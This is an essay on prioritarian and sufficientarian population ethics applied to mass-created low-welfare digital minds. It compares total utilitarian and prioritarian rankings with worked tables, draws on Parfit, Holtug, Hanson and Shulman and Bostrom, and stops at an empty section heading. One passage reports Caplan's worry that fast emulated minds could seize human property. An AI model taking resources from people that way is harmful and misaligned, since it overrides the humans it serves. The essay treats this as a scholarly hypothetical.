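# Prioritarian and sufficientarian population ethics and the creation of low-welfare digital minds

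## Low-welfare digital minds and the ethics of adding lives

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many individuals will live and how good their lives will be. Its usual examples involve humans, such as whether to have a child, or whether a crowded planet of contented people would be better than a less crowded planet of happier ones. Digital minds raise the same questions. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has welfare, and it could be an AI system or an emulated human brain. Someone with a computing budget could use it to run a few digital minds whose lives flourish, run very many whose lives are barely good, or spend the money on humans who are already alive.

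People who simply add up welfare may well conclude that the best option is to create many digital minds with barely good lives, even if this leaves less for humans. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and sufficientarians care most about bringing everyone up to a certain level. Whether they would reject this option depends on some definitions, although both seem at first as if they would.

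### Lifetime welfare and the comparison of outcomes

Lifetime welfare, written w, is a number representing how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. Zero is the neutral level. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, call a life neutral if it is no better and no worse, for the person leading it, than a life without experiences. A life at −10 is bad for its subject, and a life at 1 is slightly good. A low-welfare mind has lifetime welfare that is positive but close to zero. Its life contains slightly more good than bad, so it has no reason, for its own sake, to wish it had never been created. Because w covers a whole life, it depends on length as well as quality. A mind that has one delightful hour and then ends permanently could score as low as one that runs for decades in mild boredom.

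Each of the theories below ranks outcomes, or ways the world might turn out, from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) distinguishes such rankings from the question of what anyone ought to do. Someone may agree that one outcome is better and still hold that rights forbid the act that leads to it. So the claim that creating these minds would not make things better is weaker than the claim that nobody may create them.

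In a talk, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished three kinds of comparison between outcomes. In the first, the same people exist in both outcomes, as when a pregnant woman can take a painless treatment that lets her child live to 80 instead of 40. In the second, the same number of people exist, but some of them are different people. In the third, the numbers differ, and he thought these cases raised the hardest questions. Choices about digital minds can be of any of these kinds. An operator makes a same-people choice when giving a running mind a better environment, a same-number choice when picking one of two designs for a single server, and a different-number choice when deciding how many copies to run. Many familiar arguments for helping the badly off concern people who will exist whatever happens, so they don't automatically apply to the question of whether to create a new, badly-off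 life.

### Total utilitarianism and the repugnant conclusion

According to total utilitarianism, one population is better than another if its total welfare is greater. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, compares 100 people at welfare 10 with 200 people at welfare 5. Both populations have a total of 1,000, so on this view they are equally good. Extra welfare counts the same whether it goes to someone who already exists or comes from adding a new life.

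Suppose the computing budget could run 10 digital minds at welfare 100, run 1,500 at welfare 1, or raise 100 living people from welfare 50 to 56. The gains are 1,000, 1,500 and 600, so a total utilitarian would choose the 1,500 minds. The choice depends on how much computing each option requires. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that if welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the greatest total, and if welfare rises faster, a few giant minds do. Total utilitarians therefore need not favour large populations, but they can't reject one just because each life in it has low welfare.

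Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, considered ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life. If total welfare decides which population is better, some much larger population would be better than this one, even though its members have lives that are barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion. For example, ten lives at a welfare level of 100 have a total of 1,000, which 1,001 lives at a level of 1 exceed. If the ten lives were each at a level of one million, ten million and one lives at a level of 1 would still exceed their total.

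A series of small steps can lead to the conclusion that a huge population with very low welfare is better than a smaller one with very high welfare. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, starts by comparing one million people who have one million units of pleasure each with two million people who have 999,999 each. Many would choose the two million. The population then keeps doubling, with everyone losing one unit each time, until each person has a single unit left. No single step seems to make things worse. Sebo applies the same reasoning across kinds of mind, first to ants and later to AI systems, which might each have less welfare but could exist in astronomical numbers.

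Parfit asked readers to imagine a vast number of lives with no suffering and little else, only "muzak and potatoes", and compared their total value to the milk in a huge heap of bottles with one drop in each. He granted that limited resources would prevent anyone from choosing such a world in practice, but he thought this was only a technical obstacle, which a few assumptions about resources would remove. Cheap computing would be one such assumption. If people could copy minds like software and run them at little cost, his imaginary choice would be much closer to a real one.

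Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and deny that it is repugnant. *Population Ethics* lists several reasons, including that people have a poor feel for very large numbers and forget that a life barely worth living is still worth living. It also reports the complaint that picturing such lives as muzak and potatoes is misleading, because lives like that would not be worth living. I think this complaint is especially strong for digital minds, since someone who hears "a billion low-welfare minds" and imagines drudges in a server farm is probably imagining lives with negative welfare, which total utilitarians also object to creating.

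### Priority and sufficiency

Prioritarianism came to prominence through a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. He could move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, gave the healthy child a welfare level of 20 and the other child 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The total is higher in the suburb, 34 against 30, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the child who is worse off.

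One possible explanation is that inequality is bad. Parfit proposed another, the Priority View, which holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The extra weight depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms, rather than relative to others. Parfit compared this to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A benefit to a badly-off mind would therefore have its extra weight even if no better-off human had ever existed.

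Prioritarians hold that a welfare gain of a given size has less moral importance when it goes to someone better off. Someone who rises from 99 to 100 units of welfare gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10, but on this view the second gain matters more. This is different from the familiar point that the same amount of money does more for the poor.

In the standard formal version of prioritarianism, a priority function g converts each person's welfare into a score, and the sum of the scores ranks the outcomes. More welfare always raises a person's score, but each additional unit raises it by less. Total prioritarianism extends this to populations of different sizes, with g(0) = 0. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the ranking when the same people exist in both outcomes, but when the numbers differ, the constant is added once for every extra life and can determine whether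 that life counts as an improvement.

The table uses the function g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/10) only for illustration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that prioritarianism is a family of rankings, one for each choice of function.

| Lifetime welfare w | Score g(w) | Score added by one more unit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −10 | −1.718 | 0.259 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.035 |
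| 20 | 0.865 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.000004 |

No life can score more than 1 on this function, however good it is. A life at −10 subtracts about 2.7 times as much as a life at 10 adds.

The example function still ranks the suburb above the city in Nagel's case, by 1.511 to 1.497. The one unit that the worse-off child would gain in the city is worth 0.039, while the five units that the healthy child would gain in the suburb are worth 0.053. This is consistent with the view, since Parfit allowed that large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh smaller benefits to the worse off, and he left how much larger they must be to judgement. A more sharply curved function, such as the same formula with 5 in place of 10, ranks the city higher.

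Sufficientarians give priority to the worse off only below a sufficiency threshold, θ, at which a person has enough. On a common version, a unit of welfare for the rich counts as much as a unit for the super-rich. Roger Crisp set the threshold at the level where compassion no longer applies, and gave absolute priority to people below it, so that any net improvement there outweighs every gain above. The threshold is different from the neutral level. If θ is 20, a digital mind at 1 has a life that is good for it but still falls 19 units short of enough. Whether creating it makes the world worse depends on the kind of sufficientarianism, since some kinds count only shortfalls and others also count gains above the threshold.

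### An argument for leaving resources with humans

These pieces fit together into an argument that prioritarian and sufficientarian views protect humans from being crowded out:

1. Digital minds that people create in large numbers would have low welfare.
2. On prioritarian or sufficientarian views, adding such minds does not make the world better.
3. Resources that nobody spends on such minds stay with humans.

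If all of this is right, people who act on these views will create fewer low-welfare minds than total utilitarians would, leaving more for humans.

The claim that mass-created minds would have low welfare is a forecast about engineering and economics, which the next section examines. Low running costs alone don't establish it, because a mind could be cheap to run and have a very good life.

The six sections after that address the claim that adding them would not be good. This claim has some support in the literature. Parfit (2016) described people who hold that a life must be more than worth living before its existence makes the world better. Their view amounts to a critical level above zero, where the critical level is the welfare at which adding a life makes a population neither better nor worse. But total prioritarianism has no critical level above zero. In the table, a life at 1 scores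 0.095, so adding it is a small improvement. Total prioritarians may even prefer a large population of barely good lives to a smaller, happier population with more total welfare, a result known as the super-repugnant conclusion.

Parfit's mere addition paradox gives a more general reason for doubt. If we add 10 people at welfare level 50 to a population of 10 at 100, and the new lives are well worth living and harm nobody, it is hard to believe that we make things worse. If the better-off group then falls to 80 while the worse-off group rises to 80, utilitarians welcome the change because total welfare goes from 1,500 to 1,600. Prioritarians have a further reason to welcome it, because the gains go to the people who were worse off. So 20 people at 80 can't be worse than the original 10 at 100, and repeated moves of this kind lead towards the repugnant conclusion, in which lives are barely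 worth living. Prioritarians are badly placed to object to the levelling step, so they would have to object to the addition. *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius and Andersson 2022) goes further and treats the conclusion as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters, at least when other things are equal.

The section on dividing a budget tests the claim about resources, but the budget above already shows a problem with it. If the 1,500 low-welfare minds are ruled out, a total utilitarian would next choose the 10 flourishing ones, for a gain of 1,000, over the humans, for a gain of 600. To direct the budget to humans, a view would have to restrict more than the creation of poor lives. There is still a case for restricting creation early. Shulman and Bostrom argue that once minds with low living costs exist, even people who reject utilitarianism may have to recognize their claims.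 If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, an appeal to need could favour the minds.

This argument works only if the digital minds have welfare. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, stress how little anyone knows about which entities are conscious or how to test for it. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral standing requires consciousness. If a program has no welfare, a billion copies of it add no value on any of these views, so the problem does not arise.

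Comparing digital minds with humans also assumes that one scale can measure the welfare of both. Sebo notes that people who reject hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, might deny that the welfare of humans and ants is comparable, and someone could say the same of humans and software. Shulman and Bostrom raise a more technical problem. Multiplying every number in a mind's utility function by ten leaves its choices unchanged, so we can't tell from its choices alone whether its preferences are stronger or weaker than a human's. Total utilitarians need a common scale to add up welfare. Prioritarians need one even to identify who is worse off, and sufficientarians need one to tell whether a digital mind and a human are on the same side of a threshold.

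## Whether mass-created digital minds would have low welfare

The argument for leaving resources with humans starts with a forecast that digital minds, if people create them in large numbers, will have lives that are only slightly good. The usual reason given is that minds that are cheap to copy would compete for work until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. But a digital mind might not need much money to have an excellent life, so the forecast about welfare could be wrong even if wages do fall that low.

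### How competition could push wages down

Bostrom (2009) traces the economic argument to Thomas Malthus, an English demographer who thought that the poor could never escape poverty for long. When their lives improved, more of their children survived, until the population outgrew the food supply and most people were back at subsistence. Average wealth has nevertheless risen for the past few centuries. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) suggested that evolution may eventually favour people who want as many children as they can support, but works too slowly to keep up with a changing economy.

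He argued that digital minds would remove this protection. He imagined people learning to copy a human brain into software, making an "upload", before they can design human-level AI from scratch. A copy of an upload needs no upbringing or training, so the population can grow as fast as factories can build hardware.

His example is an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to copy herself. If she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living, she may well make it. She doesn't need savings, because the copy can borrow money to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. She keeps making copies until the wage falls to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Even a few uploads who think this way can flood the profession, since each can supply as many lawyers as the market will take.

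Suppose that running a copy costs $2 an hour, including loan repayments, and that the lawyer wants each copy to have another $1 an hour to spend on itself. Making another copy is well worth it if contract work pays $50 an hour, and still worth it at $10. Copying stops only when the wage falls to $3. If a second lawyer accepts 20 cents an hour of spending money for each copy, her copies push the wage down to $2.20 and take over the profession.

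Through the same process, the most common uploads would come to be copies of capable people who will work for very little and who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, because they are the most likely to repay. Hanson expected competition to eliminate spending that doesn't pay for itself, but not to make uploads as poor as possible, because some comforts make workers more productive.

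Shulman and Bostrom apply similar reasoning to digital minds in general. If people keep producing minds and hardware until a new mind earns only what it costs, wages could fall to what a machine needs to survive, which may be too low for a human. They also expect pressure to delete older minds and run newer, more productive ones on the same hardware. Minds deleted early would have low lifetime welfare, however pleasant their lives were. If a good year adds 1 unit of welfare, a mind that runs for 80 good years accumulates 80 units, while one that runs for a good week accumulates about 0.02.

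How much deletion matters depends on whether each copy is a separate individual. Hanson thought evolution would favour uploads who regard the end of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. If those uploads are right, a million short-lived copies might be episodes in one long life, which could have high lifetime welfare. If each copy is someone new, the same computation produces a million lives, each with very little welfare.

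Wages might not fall this far. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he expects human pay to fall to the price of machine substitutes if the substitutes are cheap and arrive quickly, regulation is light, and property rights are strong. A law limiting copying could change the outcome. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators might have to post a bond large enough to meet a new mind's needs, or obtain a permit from a fixed quota. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, however, Hanson considered a law allowing only robots that start life with enough wealth to live at leisure, and predicted that a black market would defeat it unless it was harshly enforced worldwide.

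Wages might also take a while to fall. In Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines can raise human wages at first by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, and lower them later by taking over those tasks too.

### Poor minds with good lives

Even if wages do fall to subsistence, the workers' welfare depends on where the fall ends, and Hanson described two possibilities. Wages might stop falling when almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making. Copies would then have lives that their originals consider only just worth living, which is close to the low-welfare mind of the argument. Or wages might keep falling until workers couldn't function on less. Many of them would then have accepted even lower pay if they could have survived on it, so by their own estimate their lives are better than barely worth living, and perhaps much better.

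The estimate could be wrong, because competition selects minds that are willing to carry on, and a mind could be willing to do so without enjoying much. Still, if the workers who accept the lowest pay are the ones who need least to be content, low pay is weak evidence of low welfare.

In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated brains or "ems", Hanson argues that poor ems could live quite well. They need not be hungry, sick or exhausted, and they could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement with no fixed end. Since most ems would be poor, poverty wouldn't carry the low status that it does in a rich society. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this passage in a critical review for Econlib (2016).

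Caplan replies that an em's creators could use the threat of hunger, exhaustion and pain to make it work harder. Hanson had anticipated this and pointed out that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and he thinks fear motivated them powerfully. This is a good objection, and it means that the welfare of ems depends heavily on whether they can leave. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson listed several legal positions that robots might occupy, from slaves to free minds who face eviction if they can't pay for their bodies. Which position is most common matters a lot for welfare, although Hanson said his economic conclusions didn't depend much on it.

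However, Caplan expects employers to copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and such workers would need few threats. *Superintelligence 18*, another summary from the same reading group, attributes a similar thought to Bostrom, that AI minds might live much like slaves and that their makers might select them for liking it. Someone can find that prospect disturbing, or object to servitude itself, and still think that the minds would have high welfare.

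In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described Bostrom's scenario as "brutal Malthusian competition" among billions or trillions of agents. Reviewing Hanson's book later, he predicted that employers would drug and alter ems until they thought only about the task at hand, and he doubted that such creatures would be conscious in any meaningful way. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships help people work well, so employers would often lose money by removing them. He added that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. If the workers wouldn't be conscious, as Alexander suspected, they may have no welfare at all.

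### Ways to produce welfare cheaply

Shulman and Bostrom give the main case against expecting digital minds to have poor lives. They list nine ways digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources, and think that together these make a fairly robust case that such minds will eventually be feasible. Greater efficiency doesn't always mean a better life for each mind, so the table separates the two.

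| Path | How it works | What it assumes | Effect on each life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Copies multiply until hardware runs short | Each copy counts separately | None; it adds lives |
| Cost of living | Computing and virtual goods replace food and housing | Hardware keeps getting cheaper | The same life for less money |
| Subjective speed | Fast hardware fits more experience into a year | Experienced time matters, rather than clock time | Better if the mind gets more experienced years |
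| Hedonic skew | Designers remove boredom and needless pain | Minds are conscious and designers can control their moods | Better |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures exceed anything humans can feel | Human pleasure is not close to a natural limit | Better, perhaps vastly |
| Inexpensive preferences | Minds want things that are easy to provide | Satisfying such wants counts as welfare | Better, if it does |
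| Preference strength | Minds want things more strongly than humans do | We can compare strength between minds | Better, if we can |
| Objective goods | Minds have more knowledge, friendship or achievement | These are good in themselves, beyond human levels too | Better |
| Mind scale | Very small or very large minds use computing best | Welfare does not rise in step with cost | Worse for tiny minds, better for giant ones |

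Faster copying and lower living costs make it possible to run more minds without improving any of their lives. If tiny minds are the most efficient, each could have very little welfare. So someone could accept much of what Shulman and Bostrom say and still expect digital minds to have low lifetime welfare.

The paths based on pleasure are a more direct challenge. Human pleasure is short-lived because it evolved to motivate behaviour. People enjoy food less as they get full, and they get used to things that once delighted them. An engineer could design a digital mind without these limits. Its pleasure might also be much more intense. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal or mating can gain it nearly as many, so there was stronger evolutionary pressure for extreme pain than for extreme pleasure. A designed mind's best experiences could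 be as good as the worst torments are bad.

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, as preference theories hold, a good life is even easier to provide. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would deny that satisfying this wish adds to welfare, just as they would for an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on a lawn. But a mind could have ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and achievement, and virtual reality could satisfy close equivalents of these with few resources.

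These points concern the minds engineers could build, but competition may lead them to build different ones. Competition removes comforts that cost more than they bring in. A cheerful temperament might add nothing to running costs, and it would then survive competition if cheerful minds worked as well as gloomy ones. If contentment made minds less ambitious, employers might remove it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how welfare affects productivity, and nobody knows whether that relationship would be similar in digital minds and humans.

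### Minds that work and minds that live on the proceeds

The Malthusian argument is about minds that have to support themselves by working, but not everyone in a society has to. Children and pensioners live on what others produce. A digital economy could likewise be run for the benefit of minds other than those that do the work. Workers could earn next to nothing while the owners of land, hardware and patents collect a large surplus and spend some of it on digital minds that never work and have excellent lives.

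Hanson and Caplan both expect such a surplus. In *What the Future Holds*, on Bet On It, Caplan describes their shared conclusion that intelligent machines will earn only subsistence while humans consume much more, because humans will own much more than their labour. This reasoning does not require the owners to be biological, so a trust fund could support a digital mind just as it could a human.

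Some people would have reasons to set up such funds. Experts surveyed in 2025 mentioned demand for digital companions and digital children, and ethical motives for creating many happy minds. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that a large majority of high-welfare digital minds, designed to support rules protecting humans and animals, could help keep those rules in place.

For example, suppose an economy has 1,000 digital workers with a lifetime welfare of 1, and the owners spend part of the surplus creating 50 minds with a lifetime welfare of 100. The workers are about 95% of the population but have a sixth of its total welfare. Most digital minds would have low welfare, as the argument predicts, although most digital welfare would belong to minds with very good lives.

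An opponent can reply with Hanson's selection argument that owners who spend money on minds that do no work will grow poorer relative to owners who reinvest everything, and might eventually control very little. But they could still support good lives in the meantime, and a rule that protected a small share of income for this purpose could last longer. Caplan raises a different worry on Econlib. Fast ems could live through thousands of years in one human year, so he estimates that even a 0.5% chance of each em generation seizing human property would mean about a 40% chance of seizure in any human year. Digital minds living on investments could be just as exposed to seizure.

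### Expert forecasts and current AI systems

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including 18 digital-minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that one would exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050.

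They also estimated how quickly digital minds' collective welfare capacity would grow, assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. In the median estimates, it would match that of a thousand humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. A few participants expected much slower growth. Welfare capacity is how much the minds could feel or otherwise gain and lose, so these estimates don't give the number of minds or show how good their lives would be, which could be low in welfare even for minds with a human's capacity for joy.

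Fifty-two participants also predicted the actual combined welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first is created, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the mean was 4.4, just above the neutral point of 4, and 20% expected a negative total. Some thought companies would design minds to be happy because happy minds might be more productive or easier to sell. Others worried about mistreatment, painful training and dull, repetitive work.

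A slightly positive total is compatible with almost any distribution of welfare. Every mind could have a slightly good life, or most could have wonderful lives while a large minority suffer terribly. The comment closest to supporting the low-welfare forecast was that minds might be emotionally flat or only mildly happy after training. Participants were also sceptical about minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity. Their median estimate was that these would account for 7.5% of digital welfare after ten years, and some thought companies would prefer many simpler and cheaper systems.

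The survey's definition excludes minds with much less capacity for welfare than a human, so these forecasts leave out some of the minds most likely to have low lifetime welfare. One participant expected these simpler minds to become so numerous that within a year or two their total capacity for welfare would be comparable to humanity's. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already think digital minds are likely or important.

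Current AI systems provide little evidence either way. Anthropic has begun to assess the welfare of its Claude models and has published results alongside one of them. To derive a lifetime score from such an assessment, someone would have to establish that the model has welfare at all and decide where one mind ends and the next begins. One survey participant found it plausible that large language models already have small amounts of experience scattered across enormous numbers of brief moments. If these experiences are slightly good and each moment belongs to a separate mind, there could be a great many low-welfare minds, but if all the moments belong to one mind, its lifetime welfare could be large.

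### Three cases to carry forward

The evidence doesn't settle how good these lives would be. Prioritarian and sufficientarian verdicts depend on how welfare is distributed as well as on its average. Each of the following illustrative cases has 1,000 digital minds and the same running costs.

| Case | Lifetime welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---:|
| Uniformly low welfare | All 1,000 minds at 1 | 1,000 |
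| Wide spread around a low mean | 550 minds at 10 and 450 at −10 | 1,000 |
| High welfare at low cost | All 1,000 minds at 100 | 100,000 |

The case in which all the minds have low welfare best fits the argument for leaving resources with humans, but it may be the least likely. Competition limits what minds can spend, and there is no obvious reason this would leave every one of them just above the neutral level. That could happen if wages stopped falling exactly where copies seemed barely worth making, or if all the minds were tiny or short-lived.

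A wide spread in welfare seems more likely where minds have different owners and jobs and little legal protection. Total utilitarians value the example above and the uniformly low case equally, but prioritarians rank the example lower.

Digital minds would have good lives using few resources only if designers learned how to create such lives and had a reason to, such as profit, law or concern for the minds themselves. If designers did create them, the low-welfare forecast would be false, and the argument for leaving resources with humans, which starts from that forecast, would fail.

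## Total prioritarianism and the value of one more low-welfare life

If most mass-created digital minds have lives that are only slightly good, the argument for leaving resources with humans depends on what prioritarians think of adding such lives. Total prioritarians think that adding them makes the world better. They will often rank creating a slightly good life above giving a much larger benefit to a human who is already doing well.

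### Why a new life's first units count most

For total prioritarians, the value V of an outcome containing n individuals is

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where g is the priority function and each w is one individual's lifetime welfare. Adding a life at welfare w changes V by g(w), however many others exist and however well they live. Since g(0) = 0 and g always rises, every life above the neutral level raises V and every life below it lowers V.

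*On Giving Priority to Possible Future People* (Holtug 2007) divides the welfare of a new life into units and weighs them one at a time. Each unit has slightly less moral value than the one before. A new mind's units start from zero. An existing person with positive welfare already has those early units, so any extra ones come at a higher level, where g is flatter. The table shows four ways to provide 10 units, using the example function g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/10).

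| Use of 10 units of welfare | Change | Value added |
|---|---|---:|
| Help someone whose life is bad | −10 to 0 | 1.718 |
| Create a new mind | New life at 10 | 0.632 |
| Help someone whose life is fairly good | 10 to 20 | 0.233 |
| Help someone whose life is very good | 50 to 60 | 0.004 |

Total utilitarians value all four equally. Total prioritarians value creating the mind almost three times as much as raising someone from 10 to 20, and nearly 150 times as much as raising someone from 50 to 60. Holtug accepts that this makes prioritarianism more demanding than total utilitarianism with regard to possible people.

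Helping someone at −10 ranks above creating the mind, and helping an existing person at exactly 0 would tie with it, so the ranking doesn't favor possible people as such. Holtug stresses that whether someone already exists matters only through its effect on how well off they are. He believes that coming into existence can benefit someone, but the calculation doesn't assume this. It uses only the welfare each life contains.

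Digital minds are outside the formula's usual subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers only human persons and leaves even other animals for future research. But the mathematics does not depend on species, so anyone who grants that a digital mind has welfare on the same scale would need a separate reason to exclude it.

Total prioritarians also care about how many lives a given amount of welfare is spread across. Imagine a server that produces one unit of welfare a year for 80 years. If it runs one mind throughout, that life scores 0.9997. If the operator deletes the mind every year and starts a new one, the 80 short lives score 7.6 in total. Total utilitarians count 80 units either way, but total prioritarians should prefer yearly deletion, other things being equal. They also need to know whether short-lived copies are episodes in one long life, as Hanson's uploads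 treat them, because the answer changes the score more than sevenfold.

### The repugnant and super-repugnant conclusions

If one slightly good life is a small improvement, enough such lives can outweigh any population of excellent lives. Ten billion people at welfare 100 score 0.99995 each, or just under 10 billion in total. A mind at welfare 1 scores 0.0952, so about 105.1 billion such minds would match that total. A population of 106 billion minds at welfare 1 would therefore be better than the 10 billion people.

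The same reasoning works for any g that gives slightly good lives a positive score. Ten billion excellent lives have a finite total score, and a large enough number of slightly good lives has a higher one. Total prioritarians are therefore committed to Parfit's repugnant conclusion, just as total utilitarians are.

Total prioritarians also reach the repugnant conclusion with fewer minds than total utilitarians do. They prefer the 106 billion minds, whose total welfare is only 106 billion, to the 10 billion people, whose total welfare is 1,000 billion. Holtug calls this the super-repugnant conclusion. A total utilitarian would prefer the minds only if there were more than 1,000 billion of them.

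This happens because a life's score per unit of welfare falls as its welfare rises. The mind at 1 scores about 0.095 per unit and the person at 100 scores about 0.01, so a unit in the low-welfare life counts, on average, about nine and a half times as much. Any priority function with g(0) = 0 has this pattern, because the first units of welfare get the most weight and each later unit lowers the average.

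In this example, the two views disagree when there are between about 105 billion and 1,000 billion minds. Within that range, total utilitarians choose the excellent lives and total prioritarians choose the low-welfare minds, which is the opposite of what the argument for leaving resources with humans requires. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, examines the objection that we should reject prioritarianism because it favors spreading less total welfare over more lives.

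### What depends on g having an upper limit

The repugnant conclusion requires only that slightly good lives have positive scores, and the super-repugnant conclusion requires only that g flattens. Neither requires g to have an upper limit, but the example function's limit of 1 makes some of its results more extreme.

With that limit, 11 lives at welfare 1 outrank a single life of any quality. Making the excellent lives even better barely changes the comparison. If the 10 billion people were at welfare one million instead of 100, 106 billion minds at welfare 1 would still outrank them, whereas a total utilitarian would require more than 10 million billion such minds. The limit also affects the value of helping existing people. Improving the life of someone at 50 can add at most 0.0067 to the total, less than the 0.00995 added by creating a mind at welfare 0.1.

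The square root function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses in some examples, has no upper limit. It gives a life at 100 the same score as ten lives at 1, and a life at one million the same as a thousand lives at 1. Better lives therefore continue to count for more, although by much less than under total utilitarianism.

The super-repugnant conclusion remains without the limit, and the square root makes it worse. The square root is so steep near zero that 10,000 lives at one millionth of a unit each match one life at 100, even though their total welfare is only 0.01. The example function is less steep there, so low-welfare lives need a total of about 10 units to match a life at 100, no matter how many lives share those units. The square root is also undefined for negative numbers, so prioritarians who use it need another rule for bad lives.

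*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) describes two families of functions that economists use to give extra weight to the worse off. Functions in the Kolm–Atkinson family, which includes the square root, have an upper limit only if their coefficient of inequality aversion is above 1. Those with an upper limit fall to minus infinity at zero, so total prioritarians, who need g(0) = 0, can't use them. In the Kolm–Pollak family, every function with a positive coefficient has an upper limit. The example function belongs to this family, with a coefficient of 0.1 and a constant that sets the score of a neutral life to 0.

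An upper limit does have an attraction when the population is fixed, because it limits how much one individual could have to give up for another's gain. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider two individuals who start out equally well off, one of whom can gain without limit. If the function has no upper limit, the other could have to give up everything. With the example function, the loss is never more than about 6.9 units, so a person at 50 would stay above 43. Fleurbaey and Zambrano discuss income, but they note that their analysis works for any comparable measure of how well off people are.

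This protects an existing person much better against losses that benefit other existing people than against losses that allow new minds to be created. Taking all 50 units of her welfare to benefit other people at 50 would be justified only if at least 148 of them gained, however large each gain was. Creating eleven new minds at welfare 1 would also justify it, whereas a total utilitarian would require 51.

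### Why Holtug came to prefer prioritarianism anyway

Holtug used to think that results like these counted decisively against prioritarianism in population ethics. In *Utility, Priority and Possible People* (1999), he argued that applying priority to possible people leads to the repugnant conclusion "at a faster pace" than utilitarianism does, and that mixed views that avoid this conclusion rank outcomes inconsistently. By 2007 he thought he had been wrong to prefer total utilitarianism in this area. He still accepted that prioritarianism implies the super-repugnant conclusion, but thought the view's other implications made up for this.

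The philosopher John Broome gave the name "negative repugnant conclusion" to the claim that ten billion extremely miserable lives would be better than some much larger population of lives only just worse than neutral. Total utilitarians and total prioritarians both accept it, but prioritarians require the second population to be larger. For example, total utilitarians would consider 10 billion lives at −100 better than just over 1,000 billion lives at −1. On the example function, total prioritarians would require about 2.1 million billion lives at −1.

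Holtug adds that people drawn to prioritarianism may well find the negative conclusion more disturbing than the positive one. They think it more important to raise someone from −10 to −1 than from 1 to 10, although both gains are nine units. The example function values the first improvement at 1.61 and the second at 0.54. The point is reasonable but will mostly appeal to people who already give extra weight to the worse off. Someone who rejects both repugnant conclusions can still object that total prioritarians accept them.

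Holtug also argues that prioritarianism explains why repugnant conclusions are less troubling at higher levels of welfare. If everyone in the smaller population has an ecstatic life and everyone in the larger one has an excellent life, preferring the larger population seems less bad. Total utilitarians can partly explain this, because the larger population then needs fewer people to be better. Holtug thinks it also matters that the worse-off group is doing well, which prioritarians capture by giving extra weight to the gains that raise it to that level.

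The example function makes this advantage look less secure. Add 20 units to every life in the earlier comparison, so that the 10 billion people are at 120 and the minds are at 21. Total utilitarians now require just over 57 billion minds to outweigh the people, while total prioritarians require only about 11.4 billion. Prioritarians would therefore accept lives 99 units worse in exchange for a population about 14% larger. The minds at 21 have fairly good lives, so this may not be repugnant, but it is a large sacrifice for a small increase in numbers. A function without an upper limit would require more minds.

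Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, argues that the simplest form of prioritarianism is untenable when population size varies, and proposes several revisions. Holtug points out that prioritarians can borrow the changes utilitarians have tried, including a critical level above zero, but finds none of them promising. In their encyclopedia entry, he and Matthew Adler are more cautious than he was in his 2007 article. They write that prioritarianism may seem less plausible than total utilitarianism when it comes to the repugnant conclusion, and more plausible when it comes to the negative repugnant conclusion.

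### Bad lives and batches of varied quality

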